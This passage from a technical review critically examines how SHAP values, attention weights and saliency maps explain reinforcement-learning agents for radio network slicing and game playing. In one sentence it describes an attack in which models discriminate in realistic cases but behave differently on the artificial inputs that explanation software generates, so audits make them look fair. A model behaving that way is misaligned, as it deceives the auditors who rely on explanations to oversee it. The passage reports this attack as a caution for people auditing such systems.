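Here μ sets the weight of the bonus. With three features, equal SHAP values give the highest possible entropy, 1.10, and a bonus of 0.91. SHAP values of 2, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.67 and a bonus of 1.50.

Entropy here measures how many features share the credit for a decision. Rezazadeh and colleagues instead describe low entropy as certainty about the decision, and a survey of explanation methods for Open RAN, *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (2023), likewise describes the method as maximising confidence. But an agent that looks only at channel quality might still be almost undecided between two allocations, while one that uses all three features might strongly prefer one. A good allocation usually should depend on all three, since the right number of blocks follows from the traffic, the signal quality and the available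 capacity.

The baseline was the same type of agent without the bonus. In the low-latency slice, where the permitted delay was 10 milliseconds, the median delay was 1.9 milliseconds with the bonus and 3.5 without it. In the machine-type slice, the highest share of dropped traffic, excluding outliers, was 5.2 percent with the bonus and 7.9 percent without it.

*SliceOps* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in an almost identical setting, with a similar outcome. The median delay was 1.5 milliseconds with the bonus and 3.75 without it, and the highest share of dropped traffic was 4.8 percent with the bonus and 11.7 percent without it. The baseline's dropped traffic differed by 3.8 percentage points between the two studies, which is more than the 2.7 points gained from the bonus in the first. The bonus also raised the median processing time from 6 to 16 seconds,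 although the agent needed fewer episodes to learn. *SliceOps* also reports that SHAP values varied with the choice of background data, as in Wu's study. In this method, that variation adds noise to the reward.

It is also unclear how an agent could learn from the bonus which action to prefer. The published algorithm calculates the bonus it adds to an action's reward from the previous step and a random sample of earlier decisions, so the bonus is the same whichever action the agent now takes. A constant bonus would raise the return of every action equally, by 100 times its size with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, and leave their order unchanged. The actual bonus varies over time, so it may favour actions the agent happened to take when the bonus was high. That could speed up learning, for instance by giving more weight to recent behaviour, but it would have little to do with explanation.

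Rezazadeh and colleagues also show SHAP values for one decision early in training and another at episode 500. Poor signal quality lowers the allocation to the low-latency slice in the early decision, while the slice's traffic raises it in the later one. They interpret this as the agent learning to serve demand instead of favouring users with good signals. However, they don't compare it with an agent trained without the bonus, which might have changed in the same way. The explained outputs are 7.004 and 14.269 blocks, but the agents can only allocate blocks in multiples of 10, so the scores cannot describe the final allocation exactly.

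### Training attention weights on Shapley values

Computing SHAP values during operation takes time, so some researchers train the network to produce its own importance weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing*, add an attention layer, which computes a weight for each input and multiplies the input by it before the rest of the network uses it:

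α = softmax(Ws + b)

new input = α × s, feature by feature

Here s is the state, and the network learns W and b during training. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and Sun and colleagues read them directly as feature importance.

The agent is a DDPG agent, a type of actor-critic for continuous actions. It connects five simulated vehicles to three base stations and divides the blocks among them. At regular intervals during training, the program estimates Shapley values ψ for a sample of states, using the expected return when the agent observes only some of the features. It then adds a penalty for the difference between these values and the attention weights:

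explanation loss = average of (α̂ᵢ − ψ̂ᵢ)² over all features

total loss = DDPG loss + λ × explanation loss

The hats mean that each set of values has been divided by its sum, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. Once training ends, the agent produces its weights along with each decision with almost no extra computation.

Low-latency service met its requirement 80.13 percent of the time, up from 78.0 percent, and high-throughput service 73.21 percent, up from 71.44. With random allocation, they met their requirements 33 and 34 percent of the time. The combined method also beat both plain DDPG and DDPG with attention but no Shapley values. Using both comparisons is better than using a single baseline because it separates the effect of the attention layer from that of the Shapley values. However, the gains are only about two percentage points, and Sun and colleagues do not report how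 much results varied between training runs.

They also tested the explanations directly by changing each feature, measuring how much the agent's output changed, and correlating this with the attention weights. The correlation was 0.17 for attention alone and 0.31 with Shapley values. The training improved the explanations, but the weights still account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the features' measured effects. An engineer who used them to find the cause of a bad decision would often blame the wrong feature.

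The loss function may be part of the reason. Attention weights cannot match negative Shapley values because the weights cannot be negative. If three features have Shapley values of 3, −2 and 0, the closest possible attention weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the second feature disappears from the agent's input in that state. If the values add up to a negative number, which can happen while the policy is still poor, dividing them by their sum reverses every sign. Values of −3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, −0.5 and 0, so training pushes the most weight onto the most harmful feature.

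The loss also compares Shapley values, which explain the return, with the weights of an attention layer that helps determine the action. In the lightly loaded cell described earlier, queue length determined the action but did not affect the return. Training on these Shapley values would push the attention weight for queue length towards zero there. This may do no harm, but it would change the agent's policy rather than explain the original one.

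### Rewarding explanations for their form

*Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues, 2026) rewards attention weights for their form instead of using Shapley values. Its method, AE-MAPPO, trains one PPO agent per slice to allocate power, resource blocks and computing capacity. Six attention modules help choose the allocation, each with its own purpose, such as detecting recurring patterns or interference between slices. Lu and colleagues describe the resulting weights as explanations of individual actions that require little computation.

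The reward is the weighted service quality of all slices plus an explanation term:

E = 0.3 × sparsity + 0.3 × consistency + 0.4 × faithfulness

- **Sparsity** is 1 − H / ln d, where H is the entropy of the attention weights and d the number of features. It is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 0 if all features share it equally.
- **Consistency** measures how closely the attention weights agree in similar states.
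- **Faithfulness** is the correlation between the attention weights and the rate at which service quality changes with each feature.

Each part of E can reward something other than an accurate explanation. If the agent uses two of its four features equally, its sparsity is 0.5. An explanation that put all the weight on one of them would raise E by 0.15, even though it would be less accurate. Consistency penalises an agent whose importance scores change abruptly, but a good policy's scores may change abruptly when delay is about to exceed its limit.

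The faithfulness term compares the attention weights with what affects service quality, whereas faithfulness usually means agreement with what the trained network computes. Suppose channel quality strongly affects throughput, but the later layers of the network ignore it. A high attention weight on channel quality would then get a high score even though channel quality had no effect on the agent's decision.

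In a simulated emergency, the delay in the low-latency slice reached 1.15 milliseconds, above its limit of 1 millisecond, and AE-MAPPO responded in 18 milliseconds. It raised that slice's share of the blocks from 30 to 55 percent and cut the high-throughput slice's share from 50 to 30 percent. The low-latency slice's delay fell to 0.98 milliseconds, while the high-throughput slice's delay rose from 12 to 18 milliseconds. The attention weights pointed to a full buffer and to interference from the high-throughput slice.

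Fatehi and colleagues give AE-MAPPO 94.2 percent for performance and 89 percent for explainability. Ordinary multi-agent PPO scored 93 percent for performance and 15 percent for explainability, and the best conventional agent had a performance score of 100. They do not explain how they calculated explainability. If the measure resembles E, AE-MAPPO would naturally score highest, since it was trained on E and the others were not. They do not report results for a version with the same six attention modules but no explanation term in the reward, so the effect of that term is unknown.

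### Does a better network result show a truer explanation?

The network studies differ in what they add to training and in how well their baselines isolate it.

| Work | Added to training | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and colleagues | Bonus for concentrated SHAP values | Same agent without the bonus | Median delay 1.9 ms instead of 3.5 ms |
| Sun and colleagues | Penalty for attention that differs from Shapley values | Plain agent; agent with attention only | Low-latency service met in 80.13% of cases instead of 78.0% |
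| Fatehi and colleagues | Reward for sparse, consistent and "faithful" attention | Other types of agent | Performance score of 94.2%, against 93 to 100% for conventional agents |

None of them tests a meaningless explanation in place of the real one. An experiment with programs that answer questions about photographs shows why this control is important. These programs often guess from the wording of the question alone. Two earlier methods trained them to rely on image regions that people had marked as relevant, and accuracy on a difficult test rose from about 40 percent to 48 and 49 percent. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant regions and then with random ones, and accuracy rose by the same amount, to within 0.3 points.

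The extra training signal worked by disrupting the programs' tendency to guess from the question. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84 percent to between 70 and 76 percent, which made the old shortcuts less useful and improved test results. A simple penalty that used no image regions worked almost as well, reaching 48.9 percent on the test. Training on the relevant regions made the programs focus on them somewhat more often, but only 30 percent of correct answers under one method and 20 percent under the other relied mainly on a relevant region.

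Network agents may respond differently, but the same control would be easy to run. Rezazadeh and colleagues could shuffle the order of the bonuses so that they no longer matched the SHAP values they came from. Sun and colleagues could train the attention layer on random numbers, or on Shapley values from unrelated states. If performance improved just as much, the gain would come from the added noise or constraint. If the improvement disappeared, the scores would have contained useful information for training. Even then, they might describe the finished agent poorly. Sun and colleagues' agent had the best service quality in the comparison, but its attention weights matched its behaviour only weakly.

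### What happens to a score once it affects training

Rewarding an agent for an explanation score can raise the score without making the explanation more accurate. The entropy bonus, for instance, depends on the size of the SHAP values as well as their pattern. Doubling the values in the earlier example from 2, 0 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0 raises the bonus from 1.50 to 5.64, although one feature has all the credit in both cases. Changing the units from numbers of blocks to fractions of the cell's capacity would bring all the SHAP values close to zero, and the bonus would hardly vary.

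The bonus can also differ between agents that behave identically. The two policies described earlier take the same action in every state that occurs, although one depends only on the queue and the other on both queue and delay. The first policy's marginal scores of 0.5 for queue and 0 for delay would give it a bonus of 1.51, while the second's scores of 0.25 each would give it 1.44. Training would therefore favour the first policy only because the two policies' outputs differ in states that never occur.

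In other cases, users would notice the difference. Fatehi and colleagues attribute the 5.8-point gap between AE-MAPPO and the best conventional agent to rare situations in which the attention constraints rule out unusual but effective allocations. They consider the gap acceptable because the constraints make faults easier to diagnose. *VRAIL* (2025), a study of interpretable reinforcement learning outside networking, tested bonuses based on learned feature weights and found that some versions worked well in some training runs but were unstable in others. It attributes this to the bonuses probably changing the agent's ultimate goal.

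One way to avoid this is to leave the reward unchanged. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) compute SHAP values from the critic and use them to weight the features by which the actor judges how similar two states are. What the actor learns in one state then carries over mainly to states that resemble it in the heavily weighted features. Their agents obtained higher returns in three standard control tasks, with a modest increase in running time. But Li and colleagues warn that unstable SHAP values can amplify errors and make training erratic, so they update the critic faster than the actor to let the scores settle before the policy changes. Because the scores come from the critic, they explain the predicted return rather than the action.

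Whichever method engineers use, they need to check the explanations with a measure that was not used in training. Sun and colleagues did this by changing one input at a time and observing the output. The explanation loss alone would have shown that the attention weights had moved closer to the estimated Shapley values, but not that the weights still matched the agent's behaviour only weakly.

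## When do the scores misrepresent what the policy uses?

Sun and colleagues trained attention weights to imitate Shapley values, but the weights still matched their agent's behaviour poorly. Their loss function may explain part of that, but Shapley values can also misrepresent a policy even when the software computes them exactly as defined, most often because the state features are correlated. Such correlation is hard to avoid in a radio cell, where a long queue and a long delay nearly always occur together.

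### Four policies that act alike

In the small version of the running example, the delay is high in exactly the states where the queue is long, so four rules for raising the low-latency slice's share produce the same action in every recorded state. The table gives each rule's scores when the queue is long and the delay is high. The last column shows what happens if a fault leaves the delay counter stuck at its low value.

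| The agent raises when | Conditional scores (queue, delay) | Marginal scores (queue, delay) | Delay counter stuck at "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue is long | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | Works as before |
| The delay is high | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | Never raises |
| Both are true | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Never raises |
| Either is true | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Works as before |

The fault does not affect an agent that reads only the queue, but an agent that reads only the delay never raises the share again, so low-latency packets go without the extra blocks whenever a queue builds up. Before the fault, nobody could have told the two agents apart by watching them.

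Conditional scores would not have helped, because conditional filling-in uses only outputs from recorded states, where all four rules agree. Each feature therefore gets 0.25 under every rule. Losing the delay counter does either no harm or a great deal, depending on the rule, but a score of 0.25 suggests moderate harm.

Marginal scores do distinguish the policy that reads the queue from the one that reads the delay, because marginal filling-in runs each policy on a long queue with a low delay. That combination never occurs while the counters work, but a stuck counter produces it.

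Marginal scores cannot distinguish the "both" rule from the "either" rule. Under "both", the first feature revealed adds nothing and the next adds 0.5. Under "either", the first adds 0.5 and the next adds nothing. The average is 0.25 in each case. When the queue is short and the delay is low, every score is −0.25 under both rules, so no recorded state gives them different scores. But the rules respond differently to a faulty counter. A counter stuck at "low" stops the "both" rule from ever raising the share, but the "either" rule still works. A counter stuck at "high" makes the "either" rule raise the share all the time. Running the network once on a long queue and a low delay would show which rule it uses, since it raises the share under "either" and holds it under "both".

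Training does not favour any of the four rules, because they earn the same reward as long as the counters work. Which one a network learns may depend on its random starting weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general result about this situation. When features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **faithful**: it reflects what each trained model does;
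- **stable**: it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed;
- **complete**: it puts every pair of features in order.

If one training run can produce a model that relies more on the queue and another can produce a model that relies more on the delay, a faithful ranking of the two features has to change between the models. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the features tied.

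Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also surveyed 77 public datasets for ordinary prediction tasks and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because an agent's early actions determine which states it learns from, so feature rankings for these agents are unlikely to be more stable.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report ties where the differences are too small to trust. This reduces the share of reversed pairs to below 1 percent. The averages help an engineer who wants to know which measurements agents of a given design tend to rely on. They are less useful for predicting the effect of a failed counter, because the network runs only one of those agents. A tie between queue and delay would hide that the deployed agent reads only the delay.

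### Should the calculation use states that never occur?

Janzing and colleagues defend using such states because someone can set a program's inputs to any combination of values. A stuck counter has the same effect when it gives the agent a low number while packets are still waiting. On this view, the analyst only needs to know that the inputs determine the output, not how queue, delay and channel affect one another in the cell.

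Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, question appeals to the scores' uniqueness, because each way of filling in the unknown features gives a different v and so a different set of "unique" scores. A feature that the network doesn't use can also get a nonzero score, because the guarantee of zero for unused features applies to v rather than to the network.

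They demonstrate this with a linear model that predicts how diabetes progresses in 442 patients. Training gave seven of its ten inputs a weight of zero, yet conditional filling-in gave those inputs non-zero scores. Adding tiny random noise to the data makes all ten scores identical, because no two patients then share an exact value, so any single measurement identifies the patient and therefore the prediction. The same effect may explain the all-positive scores on Mehyeddine and colleagues' German network. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar values must be to count as equal.

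Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which takes all unknown values from one chosen baseline state. An unused feature then always scores zero. But if the baseline is a quiet cell, the calculation still combines the current long queue with the baseline's short delay, which is an impossible state.

Beechey and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues object to such states. Training never corrects a network's output for a combination that never occurs, so the output there can be almost arbitrary, and marginal scores include it. In separate work, Frye and colleagues suggest using causal knowledge to divide the credit, by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A long queue causes a long delay, so the queue would always come first. For all four rules in the table, this gives the queue 0.5 and the delay 0, even if the agent reads only the delay. These scores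 are a reasonable account of what in the cell led to the action, but they would mislead a technician who wanted to know whether the delay counter matters.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two methods a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. With conditional filling-in, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose an agent raises the share only when the queue is long and the channel is poor, and that these two conditions are independent and each hold half the time. When both hold, the queue and the channel score 0.375 each. If the analyst also lists the delay, which is long exactly when the queue is, the channel's score rises to 0.42, and the queue and the delay get 0.17 each. The channel now appears far more important than the queue, although the policy hasn't changed. Even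 added together, the queue and delay scores fall short of the queue's original 0.375.

Marginal filling-in again causes problems because it creates artificial states. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally in realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. A supplier could in principle use the same method to hide that an xApp favours certain customers.

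*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. For an agent that reads only the delay, the queue's effect would be entirely indirect. This would distinguish the two single-feature agents and still show that queues matter. But the analyst has to supply a diagram of which measurements affect which, and when an agent controls the network, the effects are circular because the queue affects the allocation, which then affects the queue.

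### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even without correlated features, two policies can have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a change. Suppose two agents read only the queue length, and queues of 20, 40, 60 and 80 packets are equally common in the background data. The table shows each agent's probability of raising.

| Queue length | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Average | Score at 60 |
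|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.15 |

At 60 packets, both scores correctly show that the probability of raising is 0.15 above average. But if 20 more packets arrive, Agent A becomes more likely to raise and Agent B becomes less likely to.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. In their set-up, a user chooses a feature and a range around its current value, and has two hypotheses about the output within that range, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user must choose between them using only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other is true. Both refer to the worst case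 over all networks that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no way of using the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof shows that for any behaviour within the range and any score, some network has that behaviour and that score. One can keep the function the same within the range and change it elsewhere until the average gives the desired score, which is much like how Agent B's outputs behave here.

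The theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal filling-in meet both conditions.
- **The feature can take many values.** Some of the background values must also lie outside the range the user asks about.
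- **The network could be complicated.** The set of possible networks must include functions made of several straight pieces, as it does for ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

When features are correlated, conditional filling-in is not linear in this sense, because it gives nonzero scores to features that the function ignores. The theorem therefore does not cover it, but the four rules in the earlier table show that it too can give identical scores to policies that respond differently to a change.

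This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained agent may be too simple for the theorem to cover. If the network is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of one-feature functions that are too simple for the theorem to cover, and found that the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them.

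They also tested real networks. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases, varying one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. The user had to infer from the scores whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five datasets that were tables of measurements, which are the most like an xApp's state, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

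These results concern the engineer's second question, whether the action would change if an input changed. They do not show that SHAP miscalculates anything. A score of +0.15 is the input's exact contribution to the difference between the output and its average, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about longer queues.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the network on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of its current value, one tries n random values in that range and checks whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, this test never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

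1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five runs have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in the output within a 5 percent change in the input. If the network can respond ten times as steeply, it takes about 63 runs. Testing ten features jointly at L = 1 takes roughly 20,000 runs, still a tenth of the earlier estimate for explaining one of Delavari and Farooq's decisions with Kernel SHAP. The main difficulty is that L is usually unknown for a trained network, so the engineer has to estimate it or use a cautious value.

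### A ranking that survived random weights

The parameter-randomisation test checks whether the scores depend on what the network has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the scores and compares the two rankings. Replacing the weights removes everything the agent learned, so a ranking that reflects its learning should change considerably.

*FAROS* reports this test for its slicing agent, which has three actor networks, one for each group of users. Each actor has ten inputs and chooses among six commands. After randomisation, the feature rankings had correlations of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.83 with the originals, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With ten features, a correlation of 0.72 means that a typical feature moved only about two places. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.65 or more only about once in 40 cases.

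Most of the ranking therefore did not depend on training. One possible reason is that some inputs vary more than others. Random weights are about equally large for every input, so an input that varies ten times as much will get roughly ten times the mean absolute score. Temporal risk could then rank first because of how the designers scaled it, rather than because the actor learned to rely on it. *FAROS* does not test this explanation.

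The SHAP values could still be correct for both networks, since a network with random weights also responds more to some inputs than to others. The trained actor may depend on temporal risk more than on any other input, but the ranking is not evidence that it learned to, because an untrained network gives a similar ranking. *FAROS* therefore treats the scores as purely descriptive. They show which inputs the actor's output varied with and support no conclusion about its reasoning.

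The test would be more informative if it compared the trained actor with many random networks and looked for features whose scores clearly exceed the random range. It should also keep the scores' signs, because temporal risk can rank first for two networks even if a high risk makes one add blocks and the other remove them.

#### A top feature made from two others

This agent's inputs also overlap. Temporal risk is calculated from two other inputs, the number of blocks granted and the downlink coding scheme, with weights of about 71 and 29 percent, and is high when both are low. Temporal risk ranked first, the coding scheme third and granted blocks fourth, even though temporal risk adds no information to the other two. The actor could respond to a shortage of blocks through any mixture of the three, so how the scores divide credit among them depends on which mixture it happened to learn.

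Kumar and colleagues show how marginal filling-in creates impossible states, using a similar case in which one feature is the product of two others. Here, marginal filling-in would change the number of granted blocks without changing the risk, even though one determines the other.

The overlap also matters when a counter fails. Granted blocks enter the agent's measure of current service quality, and past values of that measure produce the forecast. An error in this count can therefore affect four of the ten inputs: granted blocks, temporal risk, current quality and predicted quality. The granted-blocks score of 0.076 covers only the direct effect. To estimate the full effect, an engineer could treat the raw measurements as the features and recompute everything derived from them whenever one changes. This would also prevent most of the impossible combinations.

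#### A removal test with an ambiguous result

Predicted service quality ranked second. To test how much the controller depended on it, *FAROS* shuffled the forecasts so that they no longer matched the situation. The mean reward rose from 0.281 to 0.320, but recovery, the share of risky situations that the controller resolved within ten steps, fell from 95.3 to 92.5 percent.

Shuffling the forecast raised the reward because the forecast is one of the reward's terms, so shuffling changed the measure of success as well as the agent's input. The test episodes start in risky conditions, where the true forecast is often poor, so a forecast from another moment would probably be better on average and earn more reward. Recovery is the more useful measure here, and it suggests that the forecast helped a little. In general, a removal test needs a performance measure that does not contain the removed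 feature.

A simple rule applies fixed thresholds to only three inputs: current quality, predicted quality and temporal risk. In the main evaluation, it resolved 97.6 percent of risky situations, while the full controller resolved 90.6 percent. The rule has an advantage because its thresholds and responses match the simulator's own equations. Its success shows that these three inputs are enough for the task in this simulator, but not that the trained actor bases its decisions on them.

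#### The command that the network receives

The SHAP values cover only the actor's proposals. A later stage, the arbiter, replaced 33,911 of 150,000 proposals, or 22.6 percent. The smaller audit mentioned earlier found interventions in about 6 percent of its rows. The larger figure comes from episodes deliberately started in risky conditions, and neither figure estimates the rate in normal operation.

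In risky states, the actors proposed taking blocks away in 16.8 percent of cases, and the arbiter rejected all of these proposals. The arbiter also uses the inputs itself. It classifies a state as risky when predicted quality falls below one threshold or temporal risk rises above another. A tiny change in risk can therefore reverse the final command while hardly affecting the actor.

Kernel SHAP could explain the actor and the arbiter together, because it needs only inputs and outputs. The output could be 1 if the final command adds blocks and 0 otherwise. *FAROS* instead records the proposal, the arbiter's choice and the executed command for each decision. Operators can use this log to see exactly when the actor's scores do not apply, without any attribution.

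### When the agent does not receive the measurements

Fiandrino and colleagues tested SHAP on slicing agents whose inputs, unlike those of the *FAROS* actor, are not quantities that an engineer can name. Each agent's software collects ten recent readings of three KPIs for each of three slices, 90 numbers in all. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, reduces them to nine, and the agent receives only those.

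SHAP identified which of the nine numbers mattered most for a decision. But each number combines several readings, so an engineer cannot tell from a high score whether the cause was a full buffer or a low bitrate. Computing the scores could also take hours on high-end graphics processors, even with few users, while an xApp has at most a second to act.

Fiandrino and colleagues then tried to replace the agent with a large set of decision trees, which lead to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and trained them to predict the agent's actions. Across six combinations of agent, traffic and number of users, the trees predicted between 19 and 59 percent of the actions correctly. The lowest and highest figures both came from the agent that prioritises low latency, so accuracy depended heavily on conditions. Even in the best case, the trees would explain the wrong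 action in about four out of ten decisions.

Each of these problems has at least a partial solution:

- **Compressed inputs.** Fiandrino and colleagues write that the autoencoder removes the direct connection between inputs and outputs. But once trained, it is a fixed function, so an engineer can join it to the agent and explain the combination in terms of the 90 readings. Successive readings of a KPI are strongly correlated, so it makes sense to treat the ten readings of each KPI in each slice as one feature. That leaves nine groups and only 512 subsets. With 100 background states, exact Shapley values then take 51,200 runs per decision, though they do not show which of the ten readings mattered.
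- **Computing time.** An engineer who investigates yesterday's fault can wait an hour for an answer. For live monitoring, FastSVERL's trained explainer needs only one forward pass, and gradient-based methods need a few hundred at most. Both are faster because they approximate or use a different definition of the score, so someone still has to check their accuracy.
- **Poor tree models.** The trees had to predict the complete action, so a correct allocation with one wrong scheduler presumably counted as an error. Separate trees for blocks and schedulers might do better. Earlier researchers succeeded in turning a video-streaming agent into decision trees, but that agent chose only one setting, the video bitrate. Whatever the design, anyone who presents a tree as an explanation should report how often it matches the agent.

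Fiandrino and colleagues chose a different route, a graph that links each action to the changes in the KPIs that follow it.

### Memory, joint actions and several agents

An agent's current inputs often depend on its earlier decisions. Suppose the agent in the running example raises the low-latency share, the queue clears, and one period later the agent holds. An attribution for "hold" credits the short queue but omits the earlier "raise" that shortened it, because each score covers only a single moment. Fiandrino and colleagues point out that such feedback makes it hard to separate causes from effects.

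Some agents also keep a memory of earlier steps. Asdikian and colleagues' admission agent does this with an LSTM layer, which had no score of its own. If the attribution software replaces the current feature values with values from other moments but keeps the current memory, it may pair a memory of heavy congestion with readings from an empty network.

One remedy is to treat the whole memory as an extra feature. Its score then shows how much of the decision depends on the past, but not which past event mattered. Another is to score each past observation separately. The *FAROS* forecast, for example, uses the last 64 values of service quality. But neighbouring values are nearly identical, so the division of credit among them would be as uncertain as it is between queue and delay.

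Each choice in a joint action has its own set of scores. The slicing agents that Fiandrino and colleagues tested choose the number of blocks and the scheduler for each of three slices. With nine inputs, these six choices produce 54 scores per decision. The choices also constrain one another, since a block given to one slice is unavailable to the others. A feature may increase the video slice's allocation only because it reduces what the low-latency slice needs, and separate scores for each slice would not show this connection.

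Comparing two complete actions is often more useful. An engineer could ask why the agent gave video 30 blocks and low-latency traffic 10, rather than 25 and 15. If the agent outputs a Q-value or a probability for each complete action, subtracting one action's Shapley values from the other's explains the difference between the two outputs, as it did for "raise" and "hold". This produces nine scores instead of 54, but the engineer has to choose the alternative action, and a different choice can give a different explanation.

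With several agents, one agent's scores can change even if its own neural network does not. Suppose the operator updates the agent for the video slice and it starts to use fewer blocks. The low-latency agent now encounters shorter queues and different combinations of inputs. Scores that use these new states as background data will differ from earlier ones, although the low-latency agent would still respond to any given state as before. Simulations can miss such effects. In the *FAROS* simulator, for instance, the three agents do not compete for a shared supply of blocks.

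Recomputing the scores after every update keeps them current but does not show why they changed. To find out, the engineer can also explain the agent each time on a fixed set of test states, using a fixed background. If those scores change by more than sampling error, the agent's neural network has changed. If only the scores on live data change, they changed because the agent is encountering different states.

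## Why is an influential feature not yet a reason, and which explanations come closer?

An attribution can describe a trained network correctly and still not tell an engineer why the agent acted. Suppose the agent in the running example has just given the low-latency slice five more blocks, and queue length has a score of +0.5. The score identifies an input, but an engineer who asks for the reason could mean any of four things:

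| Kind of reason | Example | What a score contains |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger: the condition that leads to the action | The agent raises the share once the delay passes 7 milliseconds | The inputs involved, but not the threshold or how they combine |
| The alternative: the action the agent passed over | Raising was worth 2 points more than holding | This comparison, but only if someone subtracts the scores for one action from those for the other |
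| The expected effect | The queue will clear within half a second | Nothing about what will happen, even if the score explains a predicted return |
| The trade-off | A late packet costs as much as a second of blurred video | Nothing |

The trigger and the comparison between actions are properties of the trained network. The expected effect also depends on how the cell behaves, and people set the trade-off when they wrote the reward. Explaining all four therefore requires information beyond the trained network and its inputs.

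### How a reward can make an agent cautious

The trade-off is easy to overlook because it is the same in every state. In the admission-control experiment, half of the requests the agent rejected would have fitted. Asdikian and colleagues conclude from the state scores that the agent treats high utilisation and poor connectivity as signs of risk, but the reward alone could have produced this caution.

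Let p be the probability, given what the agent observes, that the network can serve a request, and let r be the request's ratio of revenue to cost. The average immediate rewards are:

admit: p × r − 0.4 × (1 − p)

reject: 0.4 × (1 − p)

Admitting pays more when p × r is greater than 0.8 × (1 − p), which means

p > 0.8 / (r + 0.8)

For r = 0.5, the agent should admit a request only if it has more than a 62 percent chance of fitting. For r = 0.2, the threshold is 80 percent. Even for the most profitable requests, with r = 1, it is 44 percent.

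Half of the rejected requests would have fitted. If the agent could not tell which half, p was 0.5 for all of them. With r = 0.5, admitting them would have earned 0.05 per request on average, while rejecting them earned 0.2, so an agent that maximised its immediate reward would have rejected them all. If correct rejections earned no reward, the threshold for admission would fall to 44 percent, and admitting these requests would be the better choice even with the same network and measurements.

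This calculation assumes a value for r, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and covers only one step. Later rewards could favor either accepting or rejecting a request. The agent might reject a request to keep room for a more profitable one. It might also benefit from filling the network, because every later request that doesn't fit then earns 0.4 for a correct rejection, more than the agent would earn by serving a request with r = 0.3. An operator is unlikely to want an agent to prefer a full network for that reason.

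State-feature scores cannot show how the 0.4 reward for rejections affects the agent, because Shapley values compare the current state with other states and that reward is the same in all of them. An operator who saw free bandwidth near the top of the ranking might look for a fault in how the agent uses bandwidth readings. Retraining the agent with a different reward for rejections would test whether the original reward made it cautious.

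### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Researchers often supply the reasons that attribution scores leave out. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined this habit in research on agents that play Atari video games. These agents receive the screen as input, so their attributions are saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that most affect the output. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested at all, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

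Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. They used a version of the games that lets an experimenter move objects or change the score, then draws a normal screen.

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The gap in the wall of bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the gap should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either.
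- **Using the score as a guide.** In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, most when the numbers no longer followed an order, but the saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.
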